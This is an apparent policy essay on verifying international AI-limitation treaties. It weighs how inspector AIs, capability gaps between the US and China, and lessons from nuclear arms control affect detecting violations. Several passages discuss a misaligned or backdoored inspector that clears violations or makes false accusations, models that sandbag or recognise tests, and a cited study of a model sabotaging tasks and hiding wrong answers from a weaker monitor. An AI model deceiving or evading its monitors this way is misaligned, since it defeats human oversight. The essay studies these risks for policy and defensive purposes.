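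S has reason to distrust a model built by W, because the model would read S's secrets and W might have trained it to make false accusations. S can check a fingerprint by recomputing it, but to check an AI's verdict the same way, S would need a copy of the AI, which S could also practise against. If W kept the model secret, S would have to rely on the limits on the model's output.

False accusations are easier to deal with than false clearances. Cankaya suggests that an adverse verdict could identify the suspicious records by their fingerprints, so both sides would know what to examine. S could then challenge an unfair accusation even if it doesn't trust the inspector. A clearance doesn't identify any records to examine, so W has no similar way to challenge it.

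The two states could also build an inspector together or ask a third country to supply one, though each would still have to trust how the other state or the third country had trained it. Scher and Thiergart say that using an AI both sides trust would require favourable developments in AI technology.

W may depend on foreign chips even if it trains the inspector model itself, because so few companies make advanced ones. W can re-execute a job on an untrusted chip because it can compare the result with the recorded answer, but an inspector's verdict has no recorded answer to check against. W could run the same inspector on chips from unrelated manufacturers and investigate any disagreement. This might expose a tampered chip but would not expose a backdoor in the model, which would produce the same false verdict on every chip.

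### What if the inspector is misaligned?

Scher and Thiergart warn of sabotage by a misaligned AI, which could happen without any help from S. For example, an inspector AI with a goal of reducing limits on AI development could let violations pass, or make false accusations until the agreement collapsed. The threat of penalties that deters a state might not deter such an AI.

An air gap would keep such an AI from copying itself to another network, and restricting it to one-word verdicts would keep it from arguing with officials. But it could still use that one word to clear a violation.

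W could test the inspector with planted violations, though a capable model might recognise the tests and behave well only then. It would be safer to have people or a different model recheck a random sample of real workloads that the inspector had cleared. The sample would have to be large. By Cankaya's figures, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 1% of the clearances are wrong. If only 0.1% are wrong, the share of forbidden workloads in the sampling example, W would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Both figures assume that the second inspector recognises every violation it sees.

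W may therefore have to choose between a more capable inspector and one it understands better. It could also use both, as it could with a model from S. The capable model would search for violations, and an older model or human staff would confirm its clearances. Even if W didn't trust the capable model, it would be at least as likely to detect a well-disguised violation as with the older model alone, provided it investigated the alarms from both.

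## Does better AI help detection or concealment more?

Both states' AI will keep improving while an agreement is in force. People who ask whether this helps the inspector or the cheat are often asking two questions at once.

Suppose S's AI always stays one year ahead of W's. Will W's inspections work better in 2030 than in 2027? This question about equal progress is separate from how much worse W would do in 2027 if S were two years ahead. Better image analysis might make large building sites easier to find each year, even though S would always prefer a longer lead. Showing that a strong AI can fool a weak one is therefore weak evidence about how equal progress affects inspections.

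If progress speeds up, S's capability lead over W can also grow while its lead in time stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute's two estimates, described earlier, are that the length of cyberattack tasks AI can complete doubles every eight months or every 4.7 months. A one-year lead means handling tasks 2.8 times as long at the slower rate and 5.9 times as long at the faster one.

### How a new technology affects an agreement

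The political scientist Jane Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, offers a way to judge any new technology's effect on arms control. Each state needs to see enough to detect cheating, but what it sees may also help it in a war. She therefore looks at three effects:

- **Unilateral monitoring:** how much a state can learn without the other side's permission.
- **Demonstrable control:** whether an inspector can limit what it collects and prove that it has done so. The parties can fix a camera's resolution and line of sight, but a human inspector can turn his head, and nobody can check what he remembers.
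- **Concealment:** whether the technology helps a state hide things. Agreements become harder if it hides violations, but easier if it protects lawful secrets.

Small satellites do well on this test because they let a state see more without entering the other country. Drones help if a state uses them from outside, but not as part of agreed inspections, where a state could fly them off course to spy. 3D printing has mixed effects. AI is the only one of the four technologies that Vaynman expects to make agreements less likely overall.

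She thinks AI will improve unilateral monitoring, because intelligence agencies already collect more images than people can examine. But AI also fails in strange ways on unfamiliar data. It does badly on demonstrable control, because the stronger side can't be sure what the weaker side's AI might work out from the evidence. She also expects AI to be better at hiding violations than at hiding lawful secrets, though it could do both.

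Her examples of concealment are mostly about images. Researchers made small changes to a picture of a sloth that led an AI to identify it as a racing car, and others used stickers to make a street sign look like a different one. AI can also produce fake satellite images with invented roads and buildings. An American intelligence official said in 2019 that analysts could detect such fakes, but only slowly, at high cost and with extra images for comparison. If S hands over 10,000 photographs and W needs two hours to verify each, checking them all would take 20,000 hours, or ten people's work for a year, even if only 20 were fake.

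Vaynman also warns that a state could supply false records at the start of an agreement, so that later violations look normal. This could undermine the proposal to train a classifier on recordings of S's approved jobs. If S slipped forbidden work into the recordings, W's AI would learn to accept it.

These examples are evidence that fooling an AI was easier than protecting it when both sides had similar technology. But they involve image-recognition programs from 2021 or earlier, which were much weaker than today's models. Vaynman herself expects both sides to keep innovating, so that it will be uncertain who is ahead at any given time. Her conclusion is also about whether states will sign an agreement, not how many violations an inspector will catch. An AI that caught more violations could still deter S from signing if S thought W would use it to spy.

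### When forbidden and lawful uses look the same

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe study the technology an agreement limits, not the tools for monitoring it. They ask how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Opening a technology with many uses to inspectors is riskier because the inspectors may learn about much more than the agreement covers.

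| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states needed intrusive inspections, but could accept them | Cyber weapons, space weapons and recent drones: states almost never reached agreement |

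They tested this theory on 24 military technologies. Battleships, for example, had heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lacked, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspections. By the 1970s, military and civilian satellites were hard to tell apart, and American officials feared that inspections would expose sensitive information. The superpowers never agreed to ban anti-satellite weapons.

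Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a group they call the dead zone, because an outsider can't easily tell a military AI system from a civilian one and both kinds will be almost everywhere. They suggest that states might do better to restrict each other's use of AI than their possession of it, although inspectors would then find a violation only after the damage was done.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He argues that with substantial preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. He considers only large training runs on specialised chips, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Daley places such computing between the easy and hard cases. A data centre with thousands of chips is a visible industrial site, like a missile silo, but the same chips may serve a company,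 a university and an army.

Vaynman and Volpe hold monitoring ability constant, so their theory doesn't predict what a better inspector AI would change. It does suggest that better AI would be of little use where a forbidden job and a lawful one leave exactly the same evidence. No inspector, however intelligent, could use that evidence to tell them apart. W would need different evidence, which S might refuse to provide.

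### How more effort can reverse the advantage

Equal progress can also help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show this with a simple model of a cyberattack. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker is left with

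A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. Neither side can find more than N. The table shows the results for a program with ten flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if both make the same effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both helps the attacker. Once each finds more than half of the flaws, more searching helps the defender, because fewer are left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of invasions, where the defending army leaves gaps in the border until it is large enough to cover all of it.

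The last column shows the effect of a wider gap. Twice the effort doubles the attacker's results at first, but makes little difference once the defender has found eight flaws and none once it has found all ten. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) similarly argues that near a performance ceiling, having the better AI model may give little advantage, so the result depends on whether the task favours attack or defence.

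In inspection, the model's flaws correspond to ways of hiding a violation. S looks for these disguises, and W looks for the same ones so that it can recognise them. The later, defensive stage depends on three conditions, which hold for some parts of an inspection but not others.

Checking every possible disguise works only if the number of disguises is limited. This is roughly the case for hidden sites, because only so many buildings have enough power and cooling. If AI made it easy to check them all, S would run out of places to hide. The number is much less limited for language, since S can word a forbidden request in countless ways.

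W also has to be able to recognize a disguise that it knows S could use. An engineer who finds a software flaw can usually repair it, but W may know that S could present an attack on power stations as a test of its own and still be unable to tell the attack from a real test.

Finally, W must learn new disguises at least as fast as they appear. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a prediction that AI will lead to "a larger number of more complex products to defend". New chips and training methods could similarly give S new ways to hide.

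In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender does better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. If S's AI would come up with much the same hiding methods as W's, W can ask its own AI how it would hide a project and check for those methods first. This works less well as the capability gap widens, because S's AI may find methods that W's would never suggest.

Nobody has measured how far along this curve W would be. If W were at an early stage, equal progress by both sides would help S for some time before it helped W. Even near the end, W would not be completely safe. If each side knew nine of ten possible disguises, S would still know an average of 0.9 that W did not, and S needs only one that works every time.

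### Muffled nuclear explosions

States have had a similar contest over detecting and concealing nuclear tests for more than sixty years. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that distant instruments can detect. A state can weaken these waves by exploding the bomb inside a large cavity, a method called decoupling. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so a cavity that reduced ground movement to a tenth would make a magnitude 3.75 explosion register as 2.75.

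Detection of nuclear tests has improved greatly since the inspection dispute of 1963. Daley writes that a group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas for a monitoring system. Baker reports that an international network of about 300 stations now listens for explosions and samples the air for particles.

The network still can't settle every case. On 22 June 2020, a station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's main nuclear test site, about 450 miles away. A US official said in February 2026 that it was almost certainly an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Another official said China had used decoupling, according to NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart*. China denies carrying out a test.

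Independent experts were less certain. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR that the waves were consistent with an explosion, but he could not rule out a natural event because the signal was weak and came from a single station. The organisation that runs the network found two very small events 12 seconds apart and could not determine their cause. In September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

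Overall, this contest has favoured detection, because a state that wants to test in secret has to keep its explosions small. But better instruments have not removed uncertainty about the smallest events. Daley describes how opponents of a test ban assumed decoupling would be easy, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. The science limited what either side could plausibly claim, but it didn't determine how much risk was acceptable.

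The explosive power behind a magnitude 2.75 signal from a given cavity doesn't increase from year to year, but an AI training run small enough to hide becomes more valuable as better methods get more out of the same chips. W's detection threshold would therefore have to keep falling to give the same protection.

The test-ban network also shows how a weaker state can limit the effect of a capability gap. An international organisation runs the instruments, and Vaynman notes that member states have a good understanding of how the instruments work. A country can benefit from them without having the most advanced technology of its own.

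### Submarines and mobile missiles

A missile on a truck is harder to track than one in a silo because it may move before anyone can act on a satellite picture. During the 1991 Gulf War, American-led aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers for weeks without confirming that they had destroyed any. Submarines are even harder to track. During the Cold War, the US Navy listened for Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed, and the Soviet Union responded by building quieter submarines.

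Vaynman writes that mobile missiles have always been difficult for treaty inspectors to count. She thinks frequent satellite images and automatic recognition could help, and that swarms of small drones could make submarines easier to find. If she is right, AI that improves equally for both sides might help the searcher more than the hider in these cases. But decoys would improve too, and satellite images of the ground would not help find submarines.

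Concealment can also become easier because the hider learns how the searcher works. In 1979, American officials worried that the Soviet Union had obtained secrets about US spy satellites. Those secrets would have helped it hide missiles from the United States, which was checking a new arms treaty. S would gain a similar advantage by studying a copy of W's inspector AI, even if the capability gap stayed the same.

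Treaties made the searcher's task easier. Under some agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) declared their missiles' numbers, types and locations, then checked each other's declarations with satellites and inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. After the deadline for destroying these missiles, finding one was enough to prove a violation, so inspectors didn't need to know how many a state had kept.

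Baker reports that the strongest verification systems for missile limits, test bans and civilian nuclear programmes have had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record is encouraging, but it would not include violations that nobody discovered. Under an earlier system, nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. In response, governments greatly strengthened the system, partly by making it easier for inspectors to investigate suspicious sites.

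### The case for concealment

Scher and Thiergart directly consider whether highly capable AI would make verification ineffective. Their strongest argument is about speed, and applies even if both states have equally good AI. They imagine AI speeding up research so much that decades of progress happen in months. S could then change its methods of attack as quickly as it could write new software, while W would have to replace physical devices in hundreds of buildings. If ten years' worth of research took six months, a security device that took two years to design and install would be forty years' worth of research out of date by the time W could use it.

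The same problem could affect cryptography. Engineers are preparing for quantum computers that could break today's codes, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a later advance might break the replacements too. If both states found a weakness at the same time, they could agree on a new method. The danger is that only S finds it, which becomes more likely as the capability gap widens. The same is true of a new way of making chips, since W could probably adapt its inspections to a method it knew about.

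Forgery may favour S even without a capability gap. Vaynman describes a training method in which one AI network produces fake images while another tries to detect them, and both improve by competing. In theory, if both become as good as possible, the fakes match real images so closely that the detector can only guess. With perfect AI on both sides, W would likewise be left guessing if it saw only text, pictures or measurements that S could have invented.

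The best reply is that W can ask for evidence that S can't invent. A fingerprint recorded last year limits what S can show today, and a foreign power company keeps its own records. Hardware also slows S down, because even a new way of making chips needs machines, materials and electricity, which S would have to obtain without attracting attention. W would have automated researchers too, and Scher and Thiergart expect they could improve the methods for bringing out a model's full ability.

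This reply is convincing for the next few years, but less so for the world Scher and Thiergart have in mind. If AI could design and build a new industry in months, W might not recognise the signs until S had finished.

### The case for detection

Physical limits favor detection, because a large site uses power and gives off heat no matter how good AI gets. Better AI also lets W combine far more images, customs records and power readings than human analysts could.

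Each extra kind of evidence also gives S more to keep consistent, and a single contradiction could expose it. W can compare 45 pairs with ten kinds of evidence and 190 with twenty. So if better AI let W read twice as many kinds, S's story would have to stay consistent across about four times as many comparisons.

Tasks such as counting chips or comparing fingerprints may have a limit to how well they can be done, as the simple games do in the model by Engels and colleagues. If so, W could reach that limit, and S's lead would no longer matter for those tasks.

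S has a good answer to each of these points. More efficient training shrinks the physical signs that W looks for. S's AI could simulate an innocent data centre and produce all the false records from that simulation, so that the records agreed with one another. And reaching the limit of skill doesn't help W if lawful and forbidden work leave the same evidence.

But a simulation can't change records that S doesn't control, so the consistency argument is strongest when W gets evidence from several independent sources. The physics argument holds only while a dangerous project has to be large.

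### Who gains, task by task

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the aim should be to help defence either way. But the answer can help W decide what to ask to inspect.

Existing experiments provide more evidence about wider gaps than about equal progress. In OpenAI's standard monitoring tests, for example, an older model monitored a newer one, so the results don't show what would have happened if the monitor had improved as well. Engels and colleagues do address equal progress, by comparing how quickly each role improves with general ability in four games. The deceiver improved faster in only one game, but that game was the closest to an inspection.

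The judgements in the table are based on this evidence, the historical record and the earlier findings on each task. "Wider gap" means S's AI moves further ahead of W's.

| Task | Who gains from equal progress? | Who gains from a wider gap? | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding sites | W for large sites, because it can search more images and records. Probably S for small ones, because a project needs fewer chips each year. | S, if it secretly finds more efficient training methods or better hiding places. Counting new chips limits the advantage. | Moderate. Satellite studies and chip smuggling provide real data, but few cases involve a state trying to hide a site. |
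| Checking records | Probably W, because proofs become easier to produce and W can re-examine old records. Slow-to-replace hardware could reverse this. | Nobody, as long as the devices and cryptography stay secure. S gains a great deal if it secretly breaks them. | Strong for the mathematics, weak for the equipment, because nobody has built a complete system. |
| Judging intent | Probably S, because better AI can make a forbidden job look exactly like a lawful one. | S, by a large margin, since W has to interpret explanations it may not understand. | Weak to moderate. Laboratory results are mixed, and the historical evidence concerns other technologies. |
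| Measuring models | Unclear. Better ways to bring out hidden abilities help W, but models also get better at recognising tests and underperforming. | S, because W needs harder tasks and correct solutions that its own AI may not be able to provide. | Moderate for sandbagging, where experiments are direct but small. Weak for long-term trends. |

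## Does AI-based inspection need rough parity?

How much S gains from its lead depends partly on how large the lead is. The United States and China are the two states most likely to fill these roles, and most estimates that give the gap in months put American AI about seven to nine months ahead. These estimates compare only released models, though, and an inspector may have to deal with better, unreleased ones.

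### How far apart are the United States and China?

Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the leading models.

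The gap may have grown since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (late November 2026) suggests it could reach nine months. New American rules had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers had improved their defences against distillation (training a model on the output of someone else's).

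Other reports make the United States and China look almost level. In April, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference between their best models at 2.7%. According to Inc. Russia, Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of about 9% in May and about 3% in the autumn. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, calls 3% the lowest figure on record.

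These percentages compare test scores, so they depend heavily on the test. In September, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where scores are lower, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points in late November and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Rankings also change fast. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

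The lag of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is a separate measure. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but China also has closed models and the United States has open ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months. However weak W's own developers are, W can download a model only a few months behind the best public ones, as long as someone keeps publishing open-weight models and W trusts what it downloads.

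To see what these delays could mean, suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. That is slightly faster than the UK AI Security Institute's latest estimate of 4.7 months for cyberattacks.

| Comparison | Source | Lag | How many times longer the leader's tasks can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, general ability | Epoch AI | 4 months | 2 |
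| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyber tasks | Barry | 6 to 7 months | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Chinese models behind American ones, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the leading models, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months | 4 |
| Chinese models behind American ones, upper estimate for late 2026 | Tom's Hardware | 9 months | 4.8 |

A model that can complete tasks 3.4 times as long isn't necessarily 3.4 times better at deceiving an inspector. There is no established way to convert months of lead into a recognition rate.

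The gap that matters for inspection could also be much wider than the table shows. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and a government could keep its best model secret permanently. W's inspector might also be older than W's best model, because both states would need time to examine and approve it. Suppose W's released models are seven months behind S's, S's best secret model is three months ahead of its released ones, and the two states take six months to approve the inspector. The inspector would then be 16 months behind, and S's AI could handle tasks 16 times as long as the inspector could. W might have secret models of its own, but they would be of little use in an inspection if S refused to give them access to its records.

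### The argument for parity

Someone who thinks W should sign only if its AI is about as good as S's could argue as follows:

1. A more capable AI can make a violation look lawful to a less capable one.
2. W's inspections depend on its AI's judgement of evidence that S controls.
3. The agreement protects W only if W catches almost every serious violation.
4. W has no other way to make up for having the weaker AI.
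5. Therefore, W can rely on the agreement only if its AI is roughly as capable as S's.

The conclusion follows if the first four statements are true, but each of them holds only in some circumstances.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that a model only slightly ahead of its monitor can hide some things from it but not others. GPT-5.6 Sol, which monitored Astra, was still one of the two highest-ranked models in July 2026, according to The Korea Times, and Astra came out in September. Monitors that saw the full record caught almost all of Astra's sabotage, but a monitor that read only its reasoning missed most of its deliberate wrong answers.

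That second result doesn't show that a better monitor would have succeeded. Sol may have been too weak to notice the clues, or Astra may have left none. If Astra left none, a monitor at parity with Astra would have failed too, and W would have needed to see more of what Astra did.

Inspections depend on the AI's judgement when W has to decide what a job is for, but not when W compares fingerprints or counts chips.

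Whether W must catch almost everything depends on what S stands to gain, as the 20% and 91% thresholds showed. A government also has to persuade its own officials and legislators that its inspections are good enough. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that the standard for adequate verification is political rather than technical. He expects the same disputes about AI, such as how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly. He warns that the advantage will go to whoever can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement is unverifiable.

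A capability gap gives W's sceptics an especially strong argument of this kind. They can say that S's AI may have invented a method nobody in W can imagine, a claim that W's experts could never disprove. So W's government might need near parity to get an agreement approved, even where its inspectors could manage without it.

### What could take the place of parity?

The remaining premise is that nothing can make up for a weaker AI. Several things might, but most require S to give up part of its advantage.

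The simplest option is more access. Scher and Thiergart stress that access such as physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, chips could report their own location by measuring how long they take to exchange messages with servers around the world, but this requires chips that S can't tamper with. Inspectors could instead start counting the chips in person immediately. This works well for W because its inspectors can count chips as well as anyone else's.

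Access can also include equipment. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside each AI chip that would compare the chip's memory with the declared job, inside an enclosure that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The further W is behind S, the more access it has to request, but more access helps only if W can understand what it sees, and each increase exposes more of S's secrets.

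The two states could also build an inspector AI together. Securing a shared inspector would be difficult, and they would also have to decide whose methods to use. If S contributed its best methods, W would learn them. If the states used only what both already knew, the inspector would probably be no better than W's own AI. It would also become outdated quickly. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a two-year-old inspector would face AI that can complete tasks 64 times as long as the best AI could when the states built it. They would have to replace the inspector regularly and establish trust in each new version.

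S might lend W one of its own models instead. It wouldn't have to be S's latest. If W is seven months behind, a model S released three months ago would still be better than anything W has. As with any model from S, W could safely use it to raise alarms but not to clear workloads.

S would worry about what W might learn from the borrowed inspector. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from advanced US models. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny relying on this method. Long explanations of the inspector's reasoning would be ideal material for distillation. If the inspector answered only "permitted" or "not permitted", it would reveal much less, but W would find its answers harder to check.

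A third country could supply the inspector if it had good enough AI, but few countries do. In May 2025, the French developer Mistral released a model that scored 134.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a DeepSeek model released the same month scored 141.8. Those figures are old, but they suggest that a third country's inspector could easily be weaker than W's. If the third country bought a better model from one of the two leading countries, the other might not trust it.

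A third country might be more useful for its people and its neutrality. Daley imagines a technical secretariat, governed jointly by the parties, that would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access when something looked wrong. The UK AI Security Institute has already tested American models from OpenAI and a Chinese model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest leading models in early tests. But China probably wouldn't consider the institute neutral, because it runs tests together with the US government.

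### Could a limit on progress stop the gap from growing?

An agreement that limits AI might itself reduce the gap, but the kind of limit matters.

Suppose S's AI can complete tasks 3.4 times as long as W's can, a lead of seven months at the current pace. If both states slow down equally, so that task length doubles once a year, the ratio stays at 3.4, but W's lag grows to 21 months because the same progress takes three times as long. W's inspector would be at no greater disadvantage than before, and W's engineers would have more time to replace ageing equipment.

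A ceiling at S's present level would help W more. S would have to stop there, while W could continue and, at its current speed, catch up in about seven months. The two states' declared AI would then be equal, and only a secret project could reopen the gap.

Both limits create a difficulty for W at the beginning, when it would have to check that S was obeying the limit while its own AI was still behind. Inspectors would also have to cover the right activities, because a ceiling on pre-training alone would leave S free to extend its lead. Pre-training is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, and post-training improves the model afterwards. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing. Pre-training fell from 67% of the total in early 2024 to a projected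 7% in late 2026, while post-training rose from about 5% to 55%.

S would also have to agree to let W catch up, which may be the greatest obstacle. Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states. On this view, the United States should keep its lead as large as possible so that it can slow down. But a larger lead would make it harder for China to check whether the United States had done so.

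### AI that refuses to break treaties

Treaty-following AI would leave the capability gap as it is but stop S from using its better AI to cheat. *Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and Olasunkanmi, proposes that states write an "AI-guiding treaty" that their AI agents would follow even when ordered otherwise. The treaty could forbid agents to reason in ways that people can't read, automate AI research at an uncontrollable speed, or break into important national networks. A ban on unreadable reasoning would particularly help W, because its monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning.

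The proposal is meant to help states that find intrusive monitoring unacceptable. If S's agents refused to work on a forbidden project, S would have to use people, who are slower and might reveal the project. W could then worry less about each of S's millions of workloads and focus on checking whether the agents were what S claimed.

W would have to verify the agents themselves and make sure that S had no other capable models. A weaker AI would have difficulty checking the refusals, since even the investigator in AuditBench, which was probably more capable than the models it examined, found hidden behaviour at best 58% of the time. The capability gap would therefore still matter, though W could put all its effort into examining a few models.

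Someone also has to decide what the treaty means. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having agents apply the usual rules of interpretation from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or creating special rules and bodies to settle disputes. If S trained the agents, they might adopt S's reading of every unclear clause, and W might never learn that a question had come up. Their paper concentrates on agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later work, but an agreement about AI development would have to cover private agents too, since companies do much of that development.

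Scher and Thiergart think a few years of research could probably make current systems refuse to violate agreements. For much more capable systems, they think doing this may be as hard as aligning AI in general. The idea therefore looks most practical now, while capability gaps are still modest, but W might need it most later, when it looks least certain to work.

### When the stronger side does the inspecting

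In a mutual agreement, S also inspects W. S would have little trouble recognising violations, but W would have reason to fear what else S's AI could discover.

Vaynman and the political scientist Andrew Coe use this kind of fear to explain why arms control is rare. As Daley summarises their argument, access that shows whether a state is complying also exposes its weaknesses, and the problem is worst when outside observation isn't enough and inspectors have to enter places where lawful and forbidden work happen side by side. Daley's example is a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent international inspection system, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets and defensive research.

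An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can accept at least as much access as the inspector needs. Suppose S needs to examine 1% of W's workloads to be confident that W is complying, and W can accept 2%. Any figure between the two would work. If S's AI then improves, S may need only 0.5%. But W, knowing that the improved AI can work out more from each record, may now accept no more than 0.4%, which would make an agreement impossible even though S has become a better inspector. If W's limit had fallen only to 0.8%, an agreement would still be possible, so the result depends on how far each number falls.

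S must also accept W's inspections. Because its AI is weaker, W might need to see 5% of S's workloads when S will accept only 3%. A wide capability gap can therefore lead S to reject an agreement because W asks for too much access, and W to reject it because it fears that S will learn too much.

Daley describes what a capable AI could infer from seemingly harmless data. Repeated reports of total chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of broken or idle chips could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An AI that combined these data with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and scientific publications could estimate when a new model would be ready or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis.

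Stored data adds to the danger. Later audits of fixed records would help W detect old violations, but S could also re-examine everything it had learned about W. W would have to consider what S's AI might infer in five years as well as what it can infer today.

### The feedback loop

According to Daley, these problems reinforce one another. W fears what S's AI could infer, so it hands over less data. S then becomes less certain that W is complying and improves its analysis to compensate. W can no longer tell how much S might learn, so it assumes the worst and restricts access further, while S asks for more. Opponents of the agreement in S point to the remaining uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which make W more afraid of spying.

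Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder. He supports this with examples from arms control but doesn't measure how much an inspector's AI could infer, so it is unclear how strong the loop would be. The loop could also weaken if W could limit what S learns without trusting S.

Daley calls this property filterability. Inspectors should receive the answer to the compliance question separately from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he notes that this doesn't show the approach would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

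Limits on the size of an inspector's answers look promising because they hold no matter how intelligent the inspector is. But S's AI could still choose its questions more cleverly and combine the answers with other intelligence. Daley accepts that rules for official inspections can't control what intelligence agencies work out from other sources, and he expects filterability only to slow the loop.

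### Why would the leader accept inspection?

S may see little reason to let W into its data centres. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. A state that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly on power has no comparable reason for restraint.

It may also think it can get what it wants alone. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that international cooperation might be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through strict chip export controls and very good protection for its models' parameters. The US government could then limit advanced AI through its own laws, at least for a while. Current policy resembles the export-control part of this plan. After Trump and Xi met in November, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's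 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

But a large lead might not make American officials comfortable. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fears of China winning often rest on advantages that matter less than people think. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but can't turn it into useful computing without more advanced chips. If new fears keep replacing old ones, the leader may never feel far enough ahead to accept an agreement.

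S would have better reasons to agree if it were unsure how long its lead would last. Daley points out that the harm from rushing to respond to a rival's secret project could then outweigh the benefits of secrecy. S could lose its lead to such a project, so it has reason to inspect W, and W would probably demand inspections in return.

With a small gap, S is more likely to value a warning, but W may hope to overtake S and refuse to accept limits. According to VOA, McGuire thinks China's belief that it can catch up complicates any talks on AI cooperation. With a large gap, W has more reason to want limits and S has less.

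S might therefore propose to inspect W without being inspected itself, and offer chips or a share of AI's economic benefits in return. W would then have to trust S to keep paying. *Treaty-Following AI* lists the continued enforcement of such promises among the main obstacles to AI agreements. S could keep improving its AI while W did not, leaving W less and less able to object if S stopped paying. W could ask for most of the benefits early, or for the right to end its own restrictions as soon as a payment was late, but it still wouldn't know what S was doing in its data centres.

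### What the US–China dialogue has said about verification

The dialogue that the United States and China announced on 25 September 2026 has not yet produced a published plan for verifying limits on AI. Its stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the White House said the next exchange would be by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

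The plan for an incident channel also lacks detail. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the announcement didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.

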